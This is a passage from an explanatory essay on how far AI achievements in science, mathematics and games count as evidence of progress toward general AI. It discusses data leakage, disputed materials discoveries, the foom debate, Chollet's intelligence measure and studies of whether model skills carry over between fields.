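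Political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the four papers that made this comparison in leading journals and found leakage in all of them. In some, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so information about the test cases had reached the model. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

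CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, tested AlphaFold 2 on unpublished structures, which largely prevents test answers from leaking into the training data. AlphaFold 3's benchmark, however, overlapped heavily with its training data. A forecaster can therefore trust AlphaFold 2's success more than most reports about AI in science, including some about AlphaFold 3.

### Disputed discoveries of new materials

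Materials science has had several disputes about whether AI made a discovery at all. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, uses robots to mix and heat powders. It then X-rays the product and uses software to check the resulting pattern for the intended compound. *Nature* published the first results in 2023 as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues). The A-Lab had apparently made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

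Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none was new. Their main objection concerned disorder, in which two elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. Many real crystals are disordered, but in the A-Lab's target crystals each element had its own fixed positions. Leeman and colleagues thought that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. X-ray measurements can't always distinguish the ordered version of a compound from the disordered one, and the A-Lab's software checked for evidence of the target without properly ruling out known materials.

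In 2026 the A-Lab team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, published *Author Correction*, which said that by "new" they had meant new to the software that chose the targets, "not necessarily new to science". They had reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, leaving four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. *Nature* had outside experts review the new analysis, and the paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

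*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended total as 36 compounds from 57 targets. The success rate therefore fell only from 71% to 63%, and a laboratory that plans and carries out syntheses by itself is still an achievement. But the original headline was about discovery, and a robot that makes compounds chemists already knew how to make is much weaker evidence of scientific ability than one that discovers dozens of new ones.

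A later project shows how much a count of discoveries can shrink even when researchers check their own work. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports tests on 16 samples, nine of which contained either the target compound or one with the same composition but a different structure. Three of the nine nearly matched structures that a database already listed as synthesised. Another three resembled known structures that the database had wrongly labelled theoretical. The other three had no structure on record, but the team found an earlier paper reporting the synthesis of one of them.

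Computer predictions are even further from a discovery. DeepMind's GNoME database contains up to 2.2 million predicted crystals. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that its candidates were simultaneously new, credible and useful.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, claimed that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company's laboratory discover 44% more materials. Two well-known MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Economists could judge whether the paper's statistical argument made sense, but they couldn't tell from that whether the data were genuine.

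Anyone who had raised a forecast because of the MIT paper should have reversed the increase. In the invented example, this means dividing the odds by the likelihood ratio that had multiplied them. This step is easy to neglect because a retraction usually gets less attention than the original claim. Kapoor and Narayanan cite evidence that papers that fail to replicate attract more citations than papers that do replicate.

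### The Erdős claim of October 2025

Some claimed successes of general-purpose models have also been mistaken. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder reports that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". His site described a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing", and Weil deleted his post.

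The corrected result was still useful, because papers on one problem may be scattered and use different terms for the same idea. Terence Tao thought literature searches were where AI could help mathematicians most at that time. But a good search tool could find forgotten papers whether or not AGI was near, so the likelihood ratio for this result is much closer to one than it would be for ten original proofs. Bloom was able to correct the claim quickly because he knew exactly what his list meant. A forecaster without that knowledge would have been wise to wait a few days before changing her estimate.

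### Whether an older model could have done it

By May 2026 an OpenAI model had resolved an Erdős problem, the unit distance problem, and mathematicians had confirmed the proof. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepted the result but argued, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, that a new model's success doesn't show that models are improving unless older models fail at the same task. Otherwise the cause might be an unusually easy problem, better instructions to the model, or a long search through hundreds of Erdős problems for one it could solve.

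Some evidence supported Hoel's doubts. The mathematician Xiao Ma got GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to produce the same disproof. Hoel read the transcript and found few hints. Ma had told the model that a disproof existed, asked it for several profound ideas, and had it develop one of them. Hoel argued that the older model already had the ability, and that OpenAI's training had only removed the need for such prompting. He saw a similar pattern in Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release. Existing models could also find Mythos's best-known security exploit if they searched thoroughly.

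Ma's hint that Erdős's conjecture was false may have been more useful than it looks. Hoel mentions a suggestion that Erdős's authority had misled mathematicians, and the hint kept the model from being misled in the same way. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's work on reasoning, replied that the new model matters because it makes such discoveries easier. Hoel also acknowledged that outsiders don't know everything about how either model reached its result.

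Even if Hoel is right, the disproof is evidence about general-purpose models. Anyone who thought no language model could settle such a question should change their mind, whichever version did it first. Hoel's objection applies instead to the inference that models improved greatly from one version to the next and will soon improve as much again. If GPT-5.5 Pro could already produce the disproof, the ability is older than the announcement and the latest improvement was smaller than it appeared.

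Testing this requires giving older models the same problem, the same instructions and the same computing time. Developers can do this best, because outsiders can't see how many problems a company tried or how often it rewrote its instructions. Claude's two attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis come close to such a test, but they differed in more than the model version.

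## What are the arguments for and against reading these successes as progress toward general AI?

To apply Bayes' rule, a forecaster has to judge how likely a success would have been if AGI were far away. Her answer depends on what she thinks general intelligence requires. A success by a simple method is a sign that AGI is closer if a few such methods are enough, but it may mean very little if general intelligence takes thousands of separate skills or something that no current method provides.

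### AlphaGo Zero and the power of simple methods

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started with only the rules of Go. Its single neural network suggests moves for a given position. During training the program played against itself, and before each move it used the network to explore many possible continuations. This search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion, so training adjusted the network to suggest the better move. The improved network then made later searches better. After three days AlphaGo Zero played better than any person. In *A big step for AI*, the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote that AlphaGo's reliance on expert games had been an important caveat, which no longer applied.

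Eliezer Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of an old argument with Robin Hanson about whether a single AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on knowledge gathered separately in each domain and on specialised components from many companies. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. Its design was simpler than its predecessors', and one laboratory had built it. Within about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than all of them, and Yudkowsky had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

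He wrote that AlphaGo "clearly isn't" a general AI. But he argued that a narrow program should not have advanced so easily if even general AI would have to develop slowly, one domain at a time, with parts from a large market of suppliers. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can create its own experience, but people had taken centuries to learn the game in that same closed system.

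Hanson replied that computer scientists already had many simple tools that outperform people in many fields. A sorting program can put a million names in order, and linear regression finds trends in data that nobody could calculate by hand. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition to these tools. But programmers solve most real problems by combining such tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is usually the hardest part. Finding one more tool is therefore little evidence about whether simple tools alone will ever be enough. Better evidence would come from the complexity of systems that are already both strong and broad, such as the human brain.

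AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, gave both sides some support. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes it as an algorithm that can learn any two-player strategy game from its rules, given a great deal of computing power, so the method was not limited to Go. But it relies on exact rules for what each move does, and few jobs have such rules. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet wrote that he knew of no application of AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games.

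One reader of Hanson's reply suggested that he would change his own mind if AI systems kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that such evidence would be among the most relevant. Language models have since provided a good deal of it, because developers improved them largely by training bigger versions of similar networks on more data. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had been surprised by how little complexity such systems needed. He also concluded that AI could advance quickly without first learning to improve itself, so he found it more plausible that AI would be impressive but short of superintelligence for some time.

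AI systems are still complex, as developers now surround language models with search tools, programs for running code and, in the case of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, thousands of cooperating agents. But many agents running on the same model are not the specialised components Hanson had in mind. Events have favoured Yudkowsky on the need for complexity, but the evidence comes mostly from general-purpose models, so Hanson may still have been right that AlphaGo Zero by itself proved little.

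### AlphaFold 2 and what sceptics thought impossible

Yudkowsky has used AlphaFold 2 to make a different argument. In 2008 he predicted that a superintelligent AI would be able to solve protein folding, and some people asked how he knew it was solvable at all. AlphaFold 2 then predicted protein structures accurately, though it was nowhere near superintelligent. In a later discussion of molecular machines, Yudkowsky argued that the physical difficulties sceptics were listing would also have led them, in 2008, to dismiss protein structure prediction.

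His argument is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will never solve some problem, but a poor reason to think that general AI is near. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures without general intelligence, so that task, like chess, evidently doesn't require it.

It is also uncertain how far the argument extends to other problems. When someone objected that AlphaFold 2 depends on the sequences of related proteins, Yudkowsky agreed that it had not solved the harder problem of designing a protein to perform a chosen chemical function. Evolution may also have made AlphaFold 2's task easier by favoring organisms whose proteins fold reliably. A network that learns to predict how these proteins fold may do much worse on molecules that evolution never selected. AlphaFold 3's poor results on unfamiliar drug-like molecules fit this explanation.

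### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought people were wrong to call such successes steps at all. He borrowed the term *first-step fallacy* from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel to describe the belief that every improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a single path to AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Calling something a first step assumes that the remaining steps exist and lead in the same direction.

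Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists treating success in a single field as progress toward general AI among four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. Commentators called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its question-answering system, Watson, as a first step into a new era of computing, and OpenAI's GPT-3 was described as a step toward general intelligence. She places these claims in a long history of disappointments. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1980s companies invested in *expert systems*, programs that followed rules written by human specialists. These programs often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on knowledge they weren't aware of and so never wrote down.

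Dreyfus and Mitchell both identify common sense as the main obstacle. Mitchell includes in it what infants know about space, time, cause and effect, and other people, as well as the ability to draw analogies with past experience. She also warns that people misjudge the size of each step toward general AI because they barely notice the abilities they use most easily. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains for AI, but Gary Marcus pointed out that charades is much harder for a machine than Go, since it takes acting, language and a sense of what the other players are thinking.

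Developments since 2021 are the best reply to this argument. Newer language models have improved at many kinds of task together, whereas a monkey that learns to climb higher trees doesn't also get better at swimming and arithmetic. On Khoja and Hiscott's measure, the overall score roughly doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The model behind ChatGPT descended from GPT-3, one of Mitchell's examples of a supposed step. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the development of Google's Gemini models, would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. He still thinks they can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

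Dreyfus's supporters could answer that wide improvement doesn't guarantee the last step to AGI. That is true, but the improvement is still evidence that AGI is near if it would be more likely in that case than if AGI were far off. The fallacy is a serious problem for forecasters who count every improvement as progress, but much less so if they ask how surprising each improvement would be if AGI were far off.

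### Buying skill with training data

Chollet doubts that skill at any fixed task, however hard, is a sign of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have learned many other things instead. Deep Blue's engineers built the skill in directly, so Chollet sees the program as a product of their intelligence.

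He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, his measure has roughly this form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

*Priors* are the knowledge designers build in, and *experience* is the data the system learns from. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond what the priors and experience cover. A system scores well if it becomes skilled at unfamiliar tasks with little built-in knowledge and few examples.

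In an invented game with 10,000 possible positions, each position has one correct move. One program memorises the correct move for every position, while another works out the underlying rule from 50 examples. Both then play perfectly, so they would look equally good in a tournament. But the first program never faces a position it hasn't seen, so its generalisation difficulty is zero, and so is its score on Chollet's measure. If someone changes the rule, the first program needs another 10,000 examples, while the second may need only another 50.

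Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited training data, the table could master any video game but would generalise only to situations very close to ones it has seen. He calls this buying skill. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game *Dota 2*, beat top players after training on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. OpenAI Five had also learned a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

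Mathematics may be another field where developers can produce skill through large amounts of training, because a program such as Lean can check as many attempted proofs as a model can produce. If a model became good at proofs through an enormous number of checked attempts, the Riemann proof would be weaker evidence that the model could quickly learn an unrelated job. Outsiders don't know how much of this training Claude had.

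To test for intelligence in his sense, Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that require very little background knowledge. Each has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. In 2019 he thought deep learning systems were similar to his lookup table. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the original version of the test, far more than a table of stored answers should manage on new puzzles. Still, developers have known the format for years and could train models on many similar puzzles. Chollet had criticized other tests for the same reason, arguing that the tasks must be new to the developers as well as to the system.

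Even people who like Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning may find it too narrow. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Many forecasts also concern something other than efficient learning. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to *learn* tasks or only to *do* them. OpenAI's definition requires a system to do economically valuable work. Developers could meet it by giving a system enough skill at each valuable task, even if Chollet would consider that system unintelligent.

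Developers may not be able to train AI systems to a high level of skill in every field. Chollet cites research in which 30 million examples were not enough to teach a network to drive by imitation. Training is easiest where computers can generate and score examples, as in games and formal proofs. A run of successes in such fields may therefore make the remaining fields look easier than they are.

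### Many specialists instead of one general system

Specialised systems could also add up to general ability. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of systems that each perform a limited task. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could expand to cover whatever people needed. No single system would have to understand everything or pursue goals of its own.

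On Drexler's view, AlphaFold is direct progress toward general capability because it adds one more service to the collection that AI systems provide. It doesn't matter whether AlphaFold can write a letter, since another system can. The important question is how much work each new service takes to build. The collection will grow slowly if every service needs a team like DeepMind's and an archive like the Protein Data Bank, but it could grow very fast if AI systems can do most of that work.

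Evolution did not select people for chemistry or programming, yet the same brain can learn both, along with most other professions. This suggests that broad ability might arrive all at once instead of one profession at a time. But the brain could itself be a collection of specialised parts that work together in different ways, much as a carpenter can use the same saw, drill and screwdriver to build a wardrobe or a table. If intelligence works like this, a few new parts could extend it to many tasks.

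Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, go further and argue that specialisation is a better goal than AGI. They rely partly on the *No Free Lunch* theorem, which states that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can do better than average on some problems only by doing worse on others. They also point to *negative transfer*, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for its limited capacity. They conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry, and use AlphaFold as their model case.

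The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than this because it gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including endless problems with no pattern. Chollet notes that the problems people meet in the real world are a small and unusual selection. They may have enough in common for one system to handle many of them well.

Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a general system might match a specialist if it developed specialised parts internally. Some large models already send different inputs to different parts of their networks. This exception makes their prediction hard to test, because they could explain any general model's success by saying that it had specialised internally. The mathematics results of 2026 came from the same families of models that people use for everyday writing and programming, which shows at least that a specialist in mathematics doesn't have to start as a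 separate kind of machine.

One proposal would replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The measure would be how quickly a system learns something new. By that standard, AlphaFold's accuracy matters less than how long its successors would take to master another problem.

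### Hassabis and LeCun on whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025 the disagreement about generality became a public quarrel. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun told a podcast there was no such thing as general intelligence. He said people only think they are general because they can't see the problems that are beyond them. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't remember and compare enough sequences of moves, whereas computers can.

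Demis Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system could in principle learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He was also more impressed by chess than LeCun was, because brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

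In their 2026 paper, LeCun and his co-authors replied that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis had already accepted practical limits. Much of their disagreement was therefore about the word "general". Hassabis used it for what a system could learn in principle, and LeCun used it for what a system can do in practice. Hassabis's definition does not help forecasters much, because a system that needs unlimited time and data to learn a job will not replace the people who do it.

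The more important disagreement was about language models. LeCun called predictions of AGI within a year or two "complete delusion" and said that models trained on text would never get there. One of his arguments is that a language model builds its answer one piece at a time, so errors accumulate. If each piece has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces contains no errors is

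P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each piece of an answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 pieces would be entirely correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 pieces less than 0.01% of the time.

The formula assumes that each piece has the same independent chance of error and that the system can never fix a mistake, but neither has to be true. A model that works with a proof checker can find a faulty step and try again, which helps explain how a proof of 17 million lines could be correct. LeCun's argument is stronger for long tasks without a checker, such as managing a building project, where an early mistake may go unnoticed for months.

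The two men disagreed less about language models than their exchange suggested. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos a month later, both doubted that these models alone would lead to human-level intelligence.

### Capability and effect on the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also documented data leakage in machine learning, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Goldfeder and colleagues describe this as a third position, which forecasts major effects but rejects predictions of both catastrophe and utopia.

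Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and the slower process of adoption by people and organisations. For example, factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Regulation and the need for testing slow adoption further in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine. Test scores can also exaggerate how useful a system is. A model that passes a bar exam, for example, has answered questions of a kind that lawyers seldom face at work.

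Several successes fit this account. AlQuraishi expected AlphaFold 2 to have little short-term effect on drug discovery, and despite strong scores on the virology test, AI did not measurably help novices in the laboratory. Weather forecasting fits less well, since ECMWF adopted a learned model quickly, probably because it already had a system for producing, checking and distributing forecasts.

This position is compatible with an early date for AGI under some definitions. HLMI, for example, doesn't depend on adoption, so it could arrive decades before most workplaces change. People who expect faster change can reply that if AI takes over much of AI research, the companies that build it won't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research has slow parts too, including experiments and the collection of real-world data. How much those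 parts would delay AI research is unknown.

### Questions that could settle parts of the argument

Some of these disagreements come from definitions, and no experiment will resolve them. Others depend on facts that researchers could establish:

- **Complexity.** Can developers keep making models better at many tasks mainly by making them larger, or will further progress need a growing number of specialised parts? Hanson expected the second.
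- **Carry-over.** Does training on checkable tasks such as proofs also improve a model's performance at work that nobody can score easily? If it doesn't, successes in mathematics are mostly evidence about mathematics and similar fields.
- **Learning from few examples.** How much data does a model need to learn a job that neither it nor its developers have prepared for? Chollet's argument would lose much of its force if the answer were close to what a person needs.
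- **The cost of generality.** For the same amount of computing, how much better is a specialist than a general-purpose model at the specialist's own task? A large and lasting gap would favour Drexler's picture and that of Goldfeder and colleagues.
- **Long tasks without a checker.** Do models notice and repair their own mistakes over weeks of work when no program can tell them that something is wrong? LeCun's argument about accumulating errors predicts that they won't.
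- **Adoption.** How long does it take for a new ability to change what people produce, and is the delay getting shorter? Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades for the largest effects.

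## Does skill in one field carry over to others?

Alexandr Wang's claim that AI now has enough intelligence for most intellectual work assumes that ability in mathematics is a good sign of ability elsewhere. This could be true in several ways. Models that are good at mathematics may tend to be good at other things, whatever the reason. Training a model in mathematics may improve its other work. A system that predicts one kind of event accurately may also have learned principles it can apply to new problems. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, with different results.

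### Are good models good at everything?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Across a wide range of tests, pairs of tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a *general factor*, and some researchers have looked for one in language models.

They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, and calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. They then suppose that each model has a single hidden number, g, and that each test score depends partly on g and partly on things specific to that test. A test's *loading*, λ, is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing that two tests have in common, the correlation between them should be the product of their loadings:

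correlation between tests i and j = λᵢ × λⱼ

Suppose three tests have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce all three, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The squared loadings average 0.65, so g accounts for 65% of the variation in scores. With more tests, no set of loadings fits perfectly, and a computer finds the closest one.

The largest such study is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), which they later revised using scores from March 2024. They took 3,862 models from a public site, removed near-copies until 591 were left, and compared them on 12 tests, including arithmetic, medicine, law, history and common sense. Every correlation was positive, and the average was 0.73, well above the human figure. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation,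 compared with 40% to 50% in people. A test combining questions on statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics had the highest loading, 0.96, so mathematics was the best single guide to a model's overall ability in this sample.

A correlation of 0.73 still allows many exceptions. If a model scores two standard deviations above average on one test, the best guess for its score on a typical other test is 0.73 × 2, or about 1.5 standard deviations above average. The first score does not explain about 47% of the variation on the second test. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short tests drawn from the same set of elementary mathematics questions, so even scores on tests with similar names don't always correlate strongly.

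The structure of these abilities is less certain than the positive correlations. Ilić and Gignac had planned to fit a model with four narrower abilities under the general one, but it gave impossible results. After seeing the data, they settled on a model with one narrower ability, covering knowledge and reading. All 12 tests also use text, and similar tests tend to produce a stronger general factor.

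An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found that models' abilities were less unified. The average correlation across 27 tasks was 0.56, and three factors, corresponding roughly to reasoning, comprehension, and predicting the next word, described the results better than one. But the study covered only 29 models, and the three factors fit the data poorly. They scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, for which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives 0.90 as the usual minimum. The three factors were also positively correlated with one another, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

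Burnell and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). Larger models tended to be better at all three abilities in the study. This suggests that much of the general factor exists because some developers use bigger networks, more data and better methods, which help with most tasks. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the correlation between model size and general ability was 0.54.

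If so, the correlations could weaken once developers concentrate on one field. A high mathematics score was a good sign of general ability among models that had mostly improved at everything together, but it would be less reliable for a model whose developer had spent most of its extra effort on proofs. No model in either study was close to proving the Riemann Hypothesis, so applying these correlations to the models of 2026 means extrapolating far beyond the data.

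A general factor also provides no evidence about AlphaFold, because calculating the correlation between two tests requires systems that can take both, and AlphaFold can take only one. Scoring it zero on the other tests doesn't solve this. If three systems, for chess, proteins and weather, each scored 100 on their own test and zero on the other two, the correlation between any two of the tests would be −0.5, so among these systems, success on one test would predict failure on the others.

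A general-purpose model can rank high on every test and beat its predecessors at nearly everything, yet still be much weaker at some tasks than others. Khoja and Hiscott scored GPT-5 on ten abilities in October 2025 and reported that it matched or exceeded most well-educated people at reading, writing and mathematics. On a test of spatial reasoning, it scored 71%, compared with 89% for the average person. The best models of the time did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. On a visual intelligence test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures. The logic was the same in both versions, so the models probably had trouble seeing the puzzles, not solving them. These figures are a year old.

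### Does training in mathematics improve other work?

Correlations can't show whether training in one field *causes* improvement in another. To find out, researchers have to train a model on one subject and test it on others before and after. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available language model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network).

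The team trained copies of the model only on about 47,000 mathematics problems, using two methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions that had reached the right answer. In *reinforcement learning*, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on several tests. The middle column is for the copy that imitated the larger model's full reasoning.

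| Test | Before training | After imitating solutions | After rewards for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
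| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising false information (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods produced large gains in mathematics. The model that learned from rewards also improved on every other test in the table, but the one that imitated solutions got worse at programming, medicine and all four tests that need little reasoning. No one could have predicted this difference from the mathematics scores alone, which were 85.0 and 87.8.

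The imitating model seems to have picked up habits that didn't suit other tasks. Huan and colleagues asked each model to write a resignation email to a boss, and compared its word choices with those of the original model. Training had noticeably changed 158 words or word fragments for the imitating model and 14 for the rewarded model. The imitating model's changes included many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful when checking a calculation but out of place in a short email. They think reinforcement learning does less damage because the model practises on its own attempts, so training strengthens some of its existing habits without replacing the rest.

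The researchers measured carry-over by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the rewarded model, the result was about 80% for other kinds of reasoning and 29% for tasks that need little reasoning. These figures probably overstate the carry-over, because relative gains are very large when the starting score is low. Planning rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of over 500%, which is more than the gains on the other three reasoning tests combined. Leaving out the planning test lowers the reasoning figure from about 80% to 15%, and leaving out the conversation test lowers the other figure from 29% to 5%.

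Those two large gains may also have little to do with mathematics. The original model had only learned to continue text, and models like that often fail tests because they don't give their answers in the expected form. Any training that rewards clear final answers could fix this. Both training methods raised the planning score by a similar amount, which fits this explanation.

The remaining gains are smaller and mostly decrease as fields become less like mathematics. The rewarded model improved by 15 percentage points in science and 11 in programming, but by under 3 in medicine and under 1 in following instructions. Skill seems to have carried over to neighbouring fields, but not much beyond them.

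Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 models that other developers had trained for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields. Models trained with rewards again did better than those trained by imitation. These models differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence of the training method's effect.

All of these tests have answer keys, even the ones on conversation and common sense. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training on checkable tasks improves work that is hard to score, such as negotiating a contract or deciding which research question matters. The model was also small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might carry more of its skill over to other fields. The most useful result for forecasters may be that two models with nearly the same mathematics score can differ greatly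 in everything else. What the Riemann proof implies about other fields therefore depends partly on how Anthropic trained the model behind it.

### Does accurate prediction bring understanding?

A system might also carry skill into a new field by learning the principles behind its predictions. In astronomy, for example, Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses. This let him predict their positions very accurately, but the ellipses predict only orbits. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to tides, falling objects and rockets.

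Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler could also learn something like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained the type of network used in language models to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen.

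They then gave the network a new task, which was to state the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this easy for anyone who knows the masses and the distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The team gave the network the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system and trained it briefly to fill in the rest, which it did poorly. In a larger test, they trained the network on forces from thousands of simulated systems, then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. On five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One of them was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

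The task was feasible. When the team gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law for all five samples. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting positions, rather than a single law.

They found a similar pattern with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. When the team trained these networks to draw the board, the networks often drew it incorrectly. But the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the networks had learned as much about the board as their original task required.

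Even so, the Othello training was useful for other tasks. The team tested networks on which player had more discs on the board, a question that was not part of the original training. A network that had first learned to predict moves answered correctly 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an identical network trained from scratch. Partial knowledge of the board was evidently enough to help. A system can therefore carry some skill to a related task without having learned the underlying rules, although that skill may fail on tasks that depend on what it did not learn.

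#### A dispute about the orbit experiment

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each. The symbols didn't indicate that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001, so the network had to learn the layout of space from the data, and it did this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

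Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates instead, and added small random errors during training so that the network would learn to correct its own mistakes. Their network predicted orbits well but still didn't learn Newton's law. When given up to 100 earlier positions, it worked from the shape of the orbit, as Kepler did. Its internal activity contained an almost perfect record of the ellipse's shape and a much rougher one of the force.

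The force appeared clearly only when they limited the network to the two latest positions. Newton's laws show why this works. Over a short time step Δt,

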